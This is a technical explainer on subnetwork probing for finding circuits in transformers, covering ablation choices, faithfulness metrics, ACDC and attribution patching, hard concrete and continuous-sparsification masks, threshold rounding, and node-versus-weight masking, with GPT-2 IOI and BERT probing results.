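# Subnetwork probing for finding circuits: node-wise and edge-wise masks and how they fail

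## Circuits, ablation and the search for a small subnetwork

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the internal workings of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of this research looks for circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers hope that a circuit will be small enough for a person to study. Subnetwork probing is one automatic way to find one. It keeps the trained weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn a mask, which gives each part of the network a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it. The training loss falls when the behaviour is preserved and when fewer parts remain.

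The researcher first has to decide what counts as a part, what to replace a removed part with, and how to tell whether the behaviour remains.

### The transformer as a graph

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The model then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

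Heads and MLPs do not hand their results only to the layer directly above. Each of them adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: at any depth it is just the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. If $y_0$ is the embedding and $y_j$ the output of layer $j$, counting attention layers and MLPs separately, then layer $i$ computes

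$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big).$$

A head in the first layer therefore contributes directly to the input of the last MLP. This lets one draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the logits, and an edge runs from each node to every later one. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so no edge joins them. Because a node's input is a sum, one can remove a single edge by changing one term of that sum for one receiving node and leaving it unchanged for all the others.

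GPT-2 small, the model that researchers in this area use most, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, with 12 heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers. Its graph has about 32,000 edges, in large part because of a convention that gives each head separate edges into its query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it carries over. With one input per head, the count would be about 11,600. Exact totals differ slightly between papers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports 32,923 edges, while *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491. The difference of 432 is three per head, which fits the extra edges that Conmy and colleagues draw inside each head, from its query, key and value to its output.

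For GPT-2 small, a mask with one value per head and MLP has 156 entries, while a mask with one value per edge has more than 32,000. A mask can also divide the model more finely, into single neurons or into heads at particular token positions.

### Indirect object identification

Studies in this literature often use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave unfinished sentences to GPT-2 small, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

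A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the remaining one. Wang and colleagues argued that a circuit of 26 heads does roughly this. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from that name, and a group of "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Most experiments also need a corrupted version of each prompt, which has the same structure but lacks the information that the task requires. For the example above, it could be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no single answer is right. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

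Researchers still use IOI as a test case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one IOI sentence pattern and tested them on several others. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, which were about a fifth of the prompts in that run. Wang and colleagues got their 99.3% figure by comparing only the two names with each other, while the later figure presumably counts whether the right name was the model's top prediction, which would explain the higher error rate.

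### What takes the place of a removed part

To test whether part of a network matters, researchers remove it and see how the output changes. No way of removing it is neutral, because the later nodes were trained with that part always present. Ablation means replacing the part's output with a value that is supposed to be uninformative, and there are several candidates for that value.

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. This value is arbitrary, and later nodes may depend on the part's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name a head encodes, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that the head encodes a name. Every IOI prompt contains a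 repeated name, so averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the ablation should remove. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names.

With corrupted activations, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted twin, stores each part's output, and inserts those values into the run on the original prompt. The network really produces these values, and any difference from the original values comes from the difference between the two prompts. However, someone has to write the twins, and a good twin may not exist for behaviours less tightly defined than IOI. Resample ablation is a variant that takes less work. It uses the part's output on another prompt drawn at random from the same task.

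The remaining option is to learn the replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces each part's output with a single constant vector, chosen by gradient descent to keep the ablated model as close as possible to the original. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a similar method. It starts the vector at the part's mean, trains it for up to 1,000 steps to reduce the model's prediction error on the task, and stops early if the error on held-out prompts no longer improves.

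Li and Janson choose the replacement that does the least damage because ablation can hurt a model in two ways. It deletes information that later nodes need, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a name mover head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt about Alice, the rest of the network loses the name Mary and also receives a wrong name. Any constant deletes all the information the part carried about the current prompt, so when one constant hurts less than another, the difference must be spoofing. On IOI, for the median head or MLP, the damage under the learned constant was only 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this argument, most of the damage the older methods measured was an artefact of the replacement. The ranking of which parts matter under corrupted activations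 correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from learned constants, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. This is reassuring, since many of the experiments on masks rely on corrupted activations.

Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one later node receives. Hanna and colleagues write the edge version as follows. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted twin, and $i_{uv}$ equal to 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Then the input to $v$ is

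$$\sum_{u \to v} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big).$$

Keeping every edge gives an ordinary run of the model, and keeping none gives a run on the corrupted prompt. The value of $z_u$ can differ from its value in an ordinary run, since some of $u$'s own inputs may already be corrupted. If $i_{uv}$ can take values between 0 and 1, the formula describes an edge mask that gradient descent can train.

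### Measuring what survives

The natural measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The measure is easy to interpret, but it ignores every other token and has no upper limit. When Conmy and colleagues searched for IOI circuits that maximise it, they could reach values above 15, while the full model scored 4.11 on their prompts. A circuit that favours the right name so much more strongly than the model does is a poor description of the model.

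KL divergence avoids this. It compares the whole distribution over next tokens in the full model, $P$, with the distribution that the circuit gives, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so overshooting counts as an error. It also doesn't require specifying right and wrong answers. Conmy and colleagues tried several measures and thought KL divergence the least flawed, although it worked badly on one of their tasks, completing Python docstrings. For their version of the IOI circuit found by hand, the KL divergence from the full model is 0.44, and the logit difference is 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

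A circuit's faithfulness is how closely the ablated network matches the full one. Wang and colleagues define it as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The difference for their circuit was 0.46, which means it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues rescale the score so that the full model gets 1 and the model run on corrupted prompts gets 0.

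The 87% faithfulness score came from mean ablation of nodes, and it changed when *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated the test under other conditions. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating edges at specific token positions, arguably the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model, gave a median well over 100%. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, and scores from different methods are hard to compare.

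A perfectly faithful circuit can still be an incomplete explanation. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each perform the task alone, either one is faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one is wrong about how the model works. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they knocked out all the name mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. A 26-head circuit has too many subsets to check them all. Random choices of $K$ gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the best-known circuit in the field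 fails the completeness criterion on the hardest subsets tested.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. A node $v$ passes if, for some set $K$ of other nodes, removing $v$ after removing $K$ changes the circuit's performance substantially. The test removes $K$ first because backup nodes appear useless while the nodes they back up are intact. All the heads in the IOI circuit passed, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

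A comparison in the same paper shows that faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A simplified circuit without the backup heads missed the model's logit difference by only 0.1, less than the full 26-head circuit did, but it was much easier to prove incomplete. This matters for automated search because the usual objective includes faithfulness and size but not completeness.

### Searching for the circuit

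In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat circuit finding as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the subgraph whose output diverges least from the full model's, among all subgraphs that leave out at least a given share of the edges. A graph with 32,000 edges has $2^{32{,}000}$ subgraphs, so every practical method has to approximate this search.

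ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges greedily. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output towards the input. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much the KL divergence rises. It permanently removes the edge if the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, so a higher threshold yields a smaller circuit. The method is slow because each edge requires at least one run of the model. An IOI search on a simplified graph took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, and searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. CodeLlama-13B, a larger model that Bhaskar and colleagues studied, has 3.88 million edges. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC visits the edges, because each removal changes the network used to test the next edge.

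Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge, and the circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The estimate is crude, explaining only about a quarter of the variance in the true effects on the documentation-string task ($R^2 = 0.27$), although the resulting circuits matched the hand-found ones well. It also fails where the loss is flat. This rules out KL divergence as the loss, because it is at its minimum in the unablated model and its gradient is zero for every edge. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients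 (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, five in their experiments. This avoids the zero-gradient problem, allows KL divergence to be used, and gave circuits at least as faithful as EAP's on the six tasks they tried. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) chose EAP-IG because the number of passes does not grow with the model, but notes that methods that actually ablate each edge are more accurate.

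Both families evaluate edges one at a time. EAP and EAP-IG score each edge without accounting for which other edges will be in the circuit. If two heads can stand in for each other, both may get low scores and drop out, although the behaviour needs one of them. ACDC would detect that the second head had become necessary after the first was removed, but it could not revisit the first removal.

Learning a mask means choosing all the parts jointly. Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing from earlier work on linguistic probes and tested it against ACDC, with mixed results. The method adjusts every mask value at every training step, and the gradient for one part comes from a network in which many other parts are already partly or wholly ablated. A part that is largely ablated early in training can be restored later if that lowers the loss. Joint training also lets the replacement values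 change along with the mask. Li and Janson trained their constants and edge masks together, which they could not do with ACDC or EAP, because the best constants depend on which edges are missing and refitting them for each candidate circuit would take far too much computation.

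## How a mask is learned

Subnetwork probing was developed to solve a problem with ordinary probes. To find out whether a language model represents, say, parts of speech, a researcher can train a small classifier, the probe, to predict them from the model's internal vectors. High accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe may have learned the task on its own. A linear probe has little capacity to do that, but it misses anything the model encodes nonlinearly. An MLP probe can find nonlinear patterns but can also learn the task from scratch. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead searched for a subnetwork that performs the task, meaning the original model with some of its weights set to zero. The mask that defines the subnetwork can only keep or delete weights, so it has much less room than an MLP to learn something new.

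### The first experiments

Cao and colleagues worked with BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and masked 72 of its weight matrices, each 768 by 768. One mask value could cover a whole matrix (72 values in total), a neuron, meaning one column of a matrix (55,296 values), or a single weight (about 42 million values). Most of their experiments masked neurons. BERT's weights stayed fixed while gradient descent trained the mask and a small added output layer that turned BERT's final vectors into labels.

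The experiments covered part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (working out which word grammatically depends on which) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations). They compared the subnetwork probe with an MLP probe with one hidden layer and with fine-tuning the whole model. The control runs repeated everything on two reset networks, one with random encoder weights and one with random word embeddings as well. A good probe should score high on the trained network and low on the reset ones.

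| Task | Network | Subnetwork | MLP probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Trained BERT | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Encoder and embeddings reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Trained BERT | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Encoder and embeddings reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
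| Named entities | Trained BERT | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Encoder and embeddings reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe beat the MLP probe on all three tasks, by about ten points on parsing. On the reset networks, it scored much lower than the MLP probe only on named entities with everything reset. The two were within three points on parsing, and the subnetwork probe scored slightly higher on parts of speech on both reset networks. These results only partly support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that their probe is less able to learn parsing and named entities from a random network. Reset networks score so well partly because many words nearly always take the same tag, so the output layer can learn tags from the embeddings alone.

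They also compared the probes by the number of bits needed to write each one down. A mask value takes one bit, while an MLP parameter takes between 1 and 32. With only 72 bits, one per matrix, the mask still scored well on tagging and parsing, whereas the MLP probe's accuracy had already dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. These counts leave out the output layer, which both methods share.

### The objective

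Let $\phi$ be the frozen weights, $f$ the model, $L$ the loss on the task and $z$ the mask, with one value $z_i$ for each of $d$ parts. Each part also has a trainable number $\theta_i$, which controls how likely it is to stay. Cao and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\phi * z),\,y)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}P(z_i\neq 0).$$

The first term is the average task loss of the masked network over the dataset $D$. The sum in the second term is the expected number of parts kept, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it is penalized. Dividing by $d$ turns the number into a fraction, so keeping one more part with certainty adds $\lambda/d$ to the penalty. The penalty comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which does not divide by the number of parts. The same value of $\lambda$ can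 therefore give very different penalties per part in different papers.

This is an expected L0 penalty. The L0 norm of a list of numbers is how many of them are not zero. A mask value of 0.01 adds as much to the norm as a value of 1, so the only way to lower the norm is to remove a part completely. The more common L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the values, and training can lower it by shrinking all of them a little.

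Gradient descent cannot train a plain 0/1 choice. Suppose $z_i$ is 1 when $\theta_i$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Moving $\theta_i$ from 0.30 to 0.31 does not change the network, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero. At $\theta_i=0$ the loss jumps and has no derivative. The gradient therefore never indicates which parts to remove.

If each part $i$ is kept at random with probability $\pi_i$, the expected loss changes smoothly with $\pi_i$, and the expected number of parts kept is the sum of the $\pi_i$. But each training step uses one random draw of zeros and ones, which can't be differentiated with respect to the probabilities. REINFORCE, a general method for such cases, raises the probability of draws that gave a low loss. Louizos and colleagues rejected it because its gradient estimates vary too much from one draw to the next.

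Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits. They kept the penalty but dropped the output layer, replaced the loss on labels with the KL divergence from the full model, and used the mask to mix each part's clean and corrupted activations instead of scaling weights towards zero.

The change of loss matters because a mask trained on labels can outperform the model it came from. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In its training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only the direct object. On new sentences where such a phrase modified the indirect object, the model translated 47.0% exactly right. They then trained a mask on some of these sentences and tested it on the others, and the resulting subnetwork got 91.4% right. This result is useful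 for their question, which was whether the model contains an ability that it does not normally show. But the subnetwork would be a wrong description of what the full model does on those sentences, and a KL loss would have penalised the difference between their outputs.

### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues needed a random mask value that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 and can still carry a gradient. Their hard concrete distribution produces such a value in four steps.

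1. Draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $\log\frac{U}{1-U}$, which can be any real number and is centred on zero.
2. Add $\theta$, divide by a temperature $\beta$, and apply the sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1: $S=\sigma\big((\log\frac{U}{1-U}+\theta)/\beta\big)$. A lower temperature pushes $S$ closer to one end or the other.
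3. Stretch the range so that it runs from $-0.1$ to $1.1$: $\bar S=1.2\,S-0.1$.
4. Clip whatever falls outside 0 and 1: $z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar S))$.

With $\theta=0$ and $\beta=2/3$, the temperature that Louizos and colleagues used, a draw of $U=0.1$ gives $\bar S=-0.06$, so the mask value is 0. A draw of 0.3 gives a mask value of 0.16, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. All the randomness is in $U$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Once $U$ is fixed, $z$ is a deterministic function of $\theta$, and the gradient of the loss can pass through it.

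The penalty requires the probability that $z$ is not zero, which has an exact formula. The mask value is positive when $1.2\,S-0.1>0$, that is, when $S>1/12$. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{U}{1-U}+\theta\Big)>\log\frac{1/12}{11/12}=\log\frac{0.1}{1.1},$$

and therefore $\log\frac{U}{1-U}>\beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}-\theta$. Since $U$ is uniform, the probability that $\log\frac{U}{1-U}$ exceeds a number $a$ is $\sigma(-a)$. Hence

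$$P(z\neq 0)=\sigma\Big(\theta-\beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\Big).$$

For $\beta=2/3$, the term $\beta\log(0.1/1.1)$ is about $-1.60$, so the probability that $z$ is nonzero is $\sigma(1.60)\approx 0.83$ at $\theta=0$ and $\sigma(-1.40)\approx 0.20$ at $\theta=-3$. By the same reasoning, $z$ is exactly 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta-1.60)$. At $\theta=0$, about 17% of draws are exactly 0, 17% are exactly 1, and 66% lie in between.

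Only draws that step 4 leaves unclipped carry a gradient from the task loss, because a small change in $\theta$ does not change a clipped value. About 19% of draws are unclipped at $\theta=-3$, and about 1% at $\theta=-6$. As $\theta$ falls, fewer training steps give a removed part a chance to return. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients are sparse but did not expect this to cause trouble, since ordinary neural networks with rectified units also have sparse gradients.

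The timing of the penalty matters for the same reason. Cao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant. They report that this improved the search but don't explain why. Presumably the task loss can then raise $\theta$ for the parts that matter before the penalty starts to push every $\theta$ down.

Louizos and colleagues trained the network's weights and its mask together, and gave all of a neuron's weights the same randomly drawn mask value. The method can mask larger parts, such as attention heads, in the same way.

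The distribution also differs between papers. The formula Bhaskar and colleagues give for Edge Pruning, their edge-masking method, multiplies the noise by 2/3 before adding $\theta$. Under that formula, about 95% of draws at $\theta=0$ lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the mask is considerably softer, and values of $\theta$ do not carry over from one version to the other.

### Straight-through gradients and continuous sparsification

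The hard concrete distribution lets the network run with partly removed parts during training. An alternative is to use only zeros and ones when running the network and to substitute a made-up derivative when computing gradients. This usually starts from the Gumbel-sigmoid,

$$S=\sigma\Big(\frac{\theta+G_1-G_2}{\beta}\Big),\qquad G_k=-\log(-\log U_k),$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent uniform draws. *Are Neural Nets Modular* (2020), which used masks on weights to look for modules in trained networks, derives this formula from a more general one for choices among several categories. The difference $G_1-G_2$ has the same distribution as $\log\frac{U}{1-U}$, so $S$ is the same variable as in step 2 above, before stretching and clipping. It gets close to 0 and 1 without reaching either.

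With a straight-through gradient, the network runs with $z=1$ if $S>1/2$ and $z=0$ otherwise. When the training code computes the gradient, it ignores the threshold and uses the derivative of $S$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}\;\text{is replaced by}\;\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta}=\frac{S(1-S)}{\beta}.$$

A part stays with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ at any temperature $\beta$, so $\beta$ affects only the gradient. The advantage is that every training step evaluates a real subnetwork with no partly removed parts. But the gradient is biased, as Louizos and colleagues point out. It estimates the effect of a small change in the mask value, while the actual change is from fully present to fully absent. In a nonlinear network, the estimated and actual effects can have opposite signs.

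Continuous sparsification removes the randomness altogether. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, set each mask value to

$$z_i=\sigma(\kappa\,\theta_i)$$

and raise the sharpness $\kappa$ during training. (They call it $\beta$, but it works in the opposite direction to the temperature above.) At $\kappa=1$ the mask is soft and easy to train. As $\kappa$ grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function, which is 1 for positive $\theta$ and 0 for negative $\theta$. The sharpness follows $\kappa_t=\kappa_T^{\,t/T}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps. In their experiments a final value of 500 was enough to make the mask binary to within the computer's precision.

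Two parts with $\theta=0.02$ and $\theta=-0.02$ start with mask values of 0.505 and 0.495, so they are masked almost equally. When the sharpness $\kappa$ reaches 500, the values are 0.99995 and 0.00005. If the task needs the second part, its $\theta$ has to become positive before then, because at large $\kappa$ the sigmoid is nearly flat away from zero and the gradient almost disappears. The penalty, $\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\kappa\theta_i)$, is an L1 penalty on the mask values, and it approaches $\lambda$ times the number of parts kept only as those values approach 0 or 1.

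Savarese and colleagues criticized random masks for two reasons. Drawing a new mask at every step can change the network's output drastically, which makes training noisy, and the fixed mask used afterwards is not the random mask that was trained. They cite *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where the hard concrete method could not sparsify an image classifier without its accuracy falling to chance. That experiment trained the weights along with the mask, which is harder than masking a frozen network, and Bhaskar and colleagues have since used hard concrete masks on frozen language models with good results.

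Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, used continuous sparsification to find circuits. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations, such as reversing or repeating a sequence, then froze its weights and learned a separate mask over neuron outputs for each operation. They replaced each removed neuron's output with its mean. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations and scored at least 0.90 for faithfulness on their own operation, on a scale where 1 means identical output. The method also recovered every neuron of the true circuit in four transformers compiled from known programs.

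None of these experiments compares the three estimators on the same circuit task, so the choice between them rests mostly on the arguments above. The *NeuroSurgeon* software library (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) implements two of the estimators, hard concrete masks and continuous sparsification, for both weights and neurons.

### Setting a price or setting a size

When $\lambda$ is fixed, the researcher sets the penalty for keeping each part but doesn't know the circuit's size until training ends. A good value is hard to guess because it depends on the scale of the task loss and the number of parts. Most studies therefore try many values. Conmy and colleagues tried 32, from 0.01 to 250, and obtained circuits of different sizes.

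Cao and colleagues measured how a larger sparsity penalty affects accuracy. When they raised the maximum $\lambda$ from 1 to 125, the score on trained BERT fell from 93.39 to 84.86 for parts of speech, from 86.86 to 74.49 for parsing, and from 87.94 to 50.67 for named entities. At 125, the network with the reset encoder did better than the trained one on parts of speech and named entities, so the mask had removed some of what BERT had learned that these tasks needed. A large enough penalty can leave a circuit empty. To see where in BERT each task was located, they tested four penalties and chose the largest that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning. Parts of speech relied on the lowest layers, parsing on somewhat higher ones and named entities on the highest, while the subnetworks of the reset encoder were spread evenly across layers.

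The alternative is to choose the size and let training adjust the price. Write $s$ for the current sparsity, the share of parts removed, and $t$ for the target. Bhaskar and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with

$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Gradient descent changes the mask to make this term smaller, while gradient ascent changes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to make it larger. As long as the mask is denser than the target, $\lambda_1$ keeps growing, which increases the pressure to remove parts. If the mask becomes sparser than the target, $\lambda_1$ starts to fall. In the GPT-2 experiments, the target sparsity rose from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so that parts disappeared gradually.

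A target makes it easier to compare circuits of equal size across tasks or methods, but it controls size less precisely than the formula suggests. Runs usually settled slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting it above 1, even though 1 already means removing every part. They used targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. Since the mask can never reach such a target, the pressure to remove parts never reverses, and $t$ has to be tuned by trial and error, much like $\lambda$. The learning rate for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ needs tuning too. On a small transformer compiled to reverse lists, they found it easy to penalise too much or too little until they trained for longer.

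The two approaches also fail differently when the researcher chooses the penalty or the target size badly. With a fixed penalty per part, the mask can keep the many parts a behaviour needs if each one lowers the task loss by more than its penalty. With a size target, the mask has to shrink to the chosen size even if the behaviour needs more parts, and the only sign of this is a higher task loss.

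### Rounding the mask

A circuit is a list of parts, so at the end of training every mask value has to become 0 or 1. For hard concrete masks, Louizos and colleagues first remove the noise and compute

$$\hat z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,\sigma(\theta)-0.1)\big).$$

This is exactly 0 when $\theta$ is below about $-2.4$, exactly 1 when $\theta$ is above about 2.4, and fractional in between. If the goal is a smaller network, the fraction can scale the weights, but finding a circuit requires a further cut-off to decide which components are in it.

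The simplest threshold is 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues instead derive one from the mask. They take the average of all the mask values as the share of parts to keep, and search for the threshold that keeps exactly that share. Suppose that out of 100 edges, 10 have the value 1, 25 have values around 0.4 and 65 have the value 0. The average is 0.2, so the circuit gets 20 edges: the 10 with the value 1 and the 10 highest of those around 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept only the first 10. The thresholds they found usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold can also be chosen to give a circuit of any exact size.

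Rounding can damage a circuit because training never required the rounded version to work. A part with $\hat z=0.4$ has a $\theta$ of about $-0.34$, and at that value 22% of the training draws removed it completely. In the other 78%, later nodes received at least some of its output. Rounding down removes the part every time, so those nodes lose an input they usually had.

Parts that do the same job make this worse. If three interchangeable heads each have a mask value of 0.4, and the mask mixes clean and corrupted activations, each head passes on 40% of the difference between its clean and corrupted output. Together they supply 1.2 times what one fully kept head would. A threshold of 0.5 removes all three and the signal disappears, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps all three and makes the signal 2.5 times as strong as in training. Keeping just one head would come closest to the signal in training,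 but no threshold can do that when the three values are equal.

Continuous sparsification should largely avoid the problem, because rounding barely changes a mask that is already binary to within the computer's precision. This only holds if the sharpness gets high enough and no $\theta$ stays close to zero. Savarese and colleagues report that their masks trained faster and reached higher sparsity than random masks on image classifiers. They attribute these results to steadier training and to the lack of a gap between the trained mask and the final one.

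In circuit research, the faithfulness lost to rounding is harder to measure because the usual scores are computed after rounding, so they also include the loss from removing parts. In experiments by Mondorf and colleagues, for instance, accuracy on appending one string to another fell from 85% for the full model to 75% for the circuit. With a nearly binary mask, most of that drop probably comes from the missing neurons, whereas with a hard concrete mask that has many values around 0.4, it could come from either cause. Researchers could separate the two by running the continuous and rounded masks on the same held-out prompts and comparing their KL divergence from the full model, which takes only a few extra forward passes.

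## Masks on nodes

Conmy and colleagues moved the mask from weights to the outputs of nodes such as attention heads and MLPs, so that they could compare subnetwork probing with ACDC on equal terms. If $a_i$ is node $i$'s output in the current run, $a'_i$ its output on the corrupted twin and $z_i$ its mask value, the node passes on

$$h_i = z_i\,a_i + (1-z_i)\,a'_i.$$

A training step then goes like this:

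1. Run the frozen model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Draw a mask value for each node from its hard concrete distribution.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, replacing each node's output with the mixture above. Later nodes read the mixtures, so $a_i$ already reflects whatever the mask has done to earlier nodes.
4. Compute the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, add the penalty for the parts kept, and adjust the mask parameters by gradient descent.

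Conmy and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, where Cao and colleagues had varied it on a schedule.

The gradient that reaches a mask value follows from the mixing formula:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (a_i - a'_i)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}.$$

Attribution patching computes this product once, in the intact model, while subnetwork probing recomputes it at every step. If a node's output is the same on both prompts, the first factor is zero, so the loss does not counteract the penalty, and the penalty removes the node.

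### Masking weights is a different operation

Suppose a head's output along some direction is 5 on the original prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, and later nodes depend on a value of roughly 4. A weight mask that scales the head's output weights by $z$ gives $5z$, so removing the head ($z=0$) reduces the signal to 0. The head may therefore have to stay in the circuit just to supply a constant unrelated to the task. The activation mask's mixing formula gives $4+z$, so removing the head leaves a signal of 4, and the head stays only if the difference between 5 and 4 matters.

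For a whole node with zero ablation, masking weights and masking outputs are generally equivalent, since setting all of a head's output weights to zero also sets its output to zero. They differ when the mask covers single weights, because deleting some of the weights inside a head changes the function it computes, and the resulting head may do something that the trained one never did. With a mask on node outputs, every kept node still computes the function it learned in training, and only its inputs change.

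Weight masks are also useful for finding which part of a layer computes an intermediate quantity. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses them this way. In circuit probing, the researcher proposes a variable that the model might compute on the way to its answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher then trains a mask over the columns of the weight matrices in one attention or MLP block, with one value per neuron. The loss pulls together the block's outputs for inputs that share a value of the variable and pushes apart the outputs for inputs that don't. A penalty keeps the mask sparse. The loss does not use the model's final answer, and the method needs no corrupted twins.

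The first of two tests takes one example output for each value of the variable and assigns each new output to the nearest example. This works only if the masked block sorts inputs by the variable. The second test inverts the mask, deleting the selected neurons and keeping the rest, to see whether the model gets worse at its task.

Lepori and colleagues checked the method on small transformers trained on arithmetic. One learned to compute $a^2+b$ modulo 113, which requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Ordinary linear and nonlinear probes still decoded $b^2$ from the model with 100% accuracy, because $b^2$ can be computed from $b$. Circuit probing reached 54.9% accuracy on $b^2$, close to the 50% expected by chance. But inverting the mask destroyed the model's performance for both variables, so this second test means little unless the first has succeeded.

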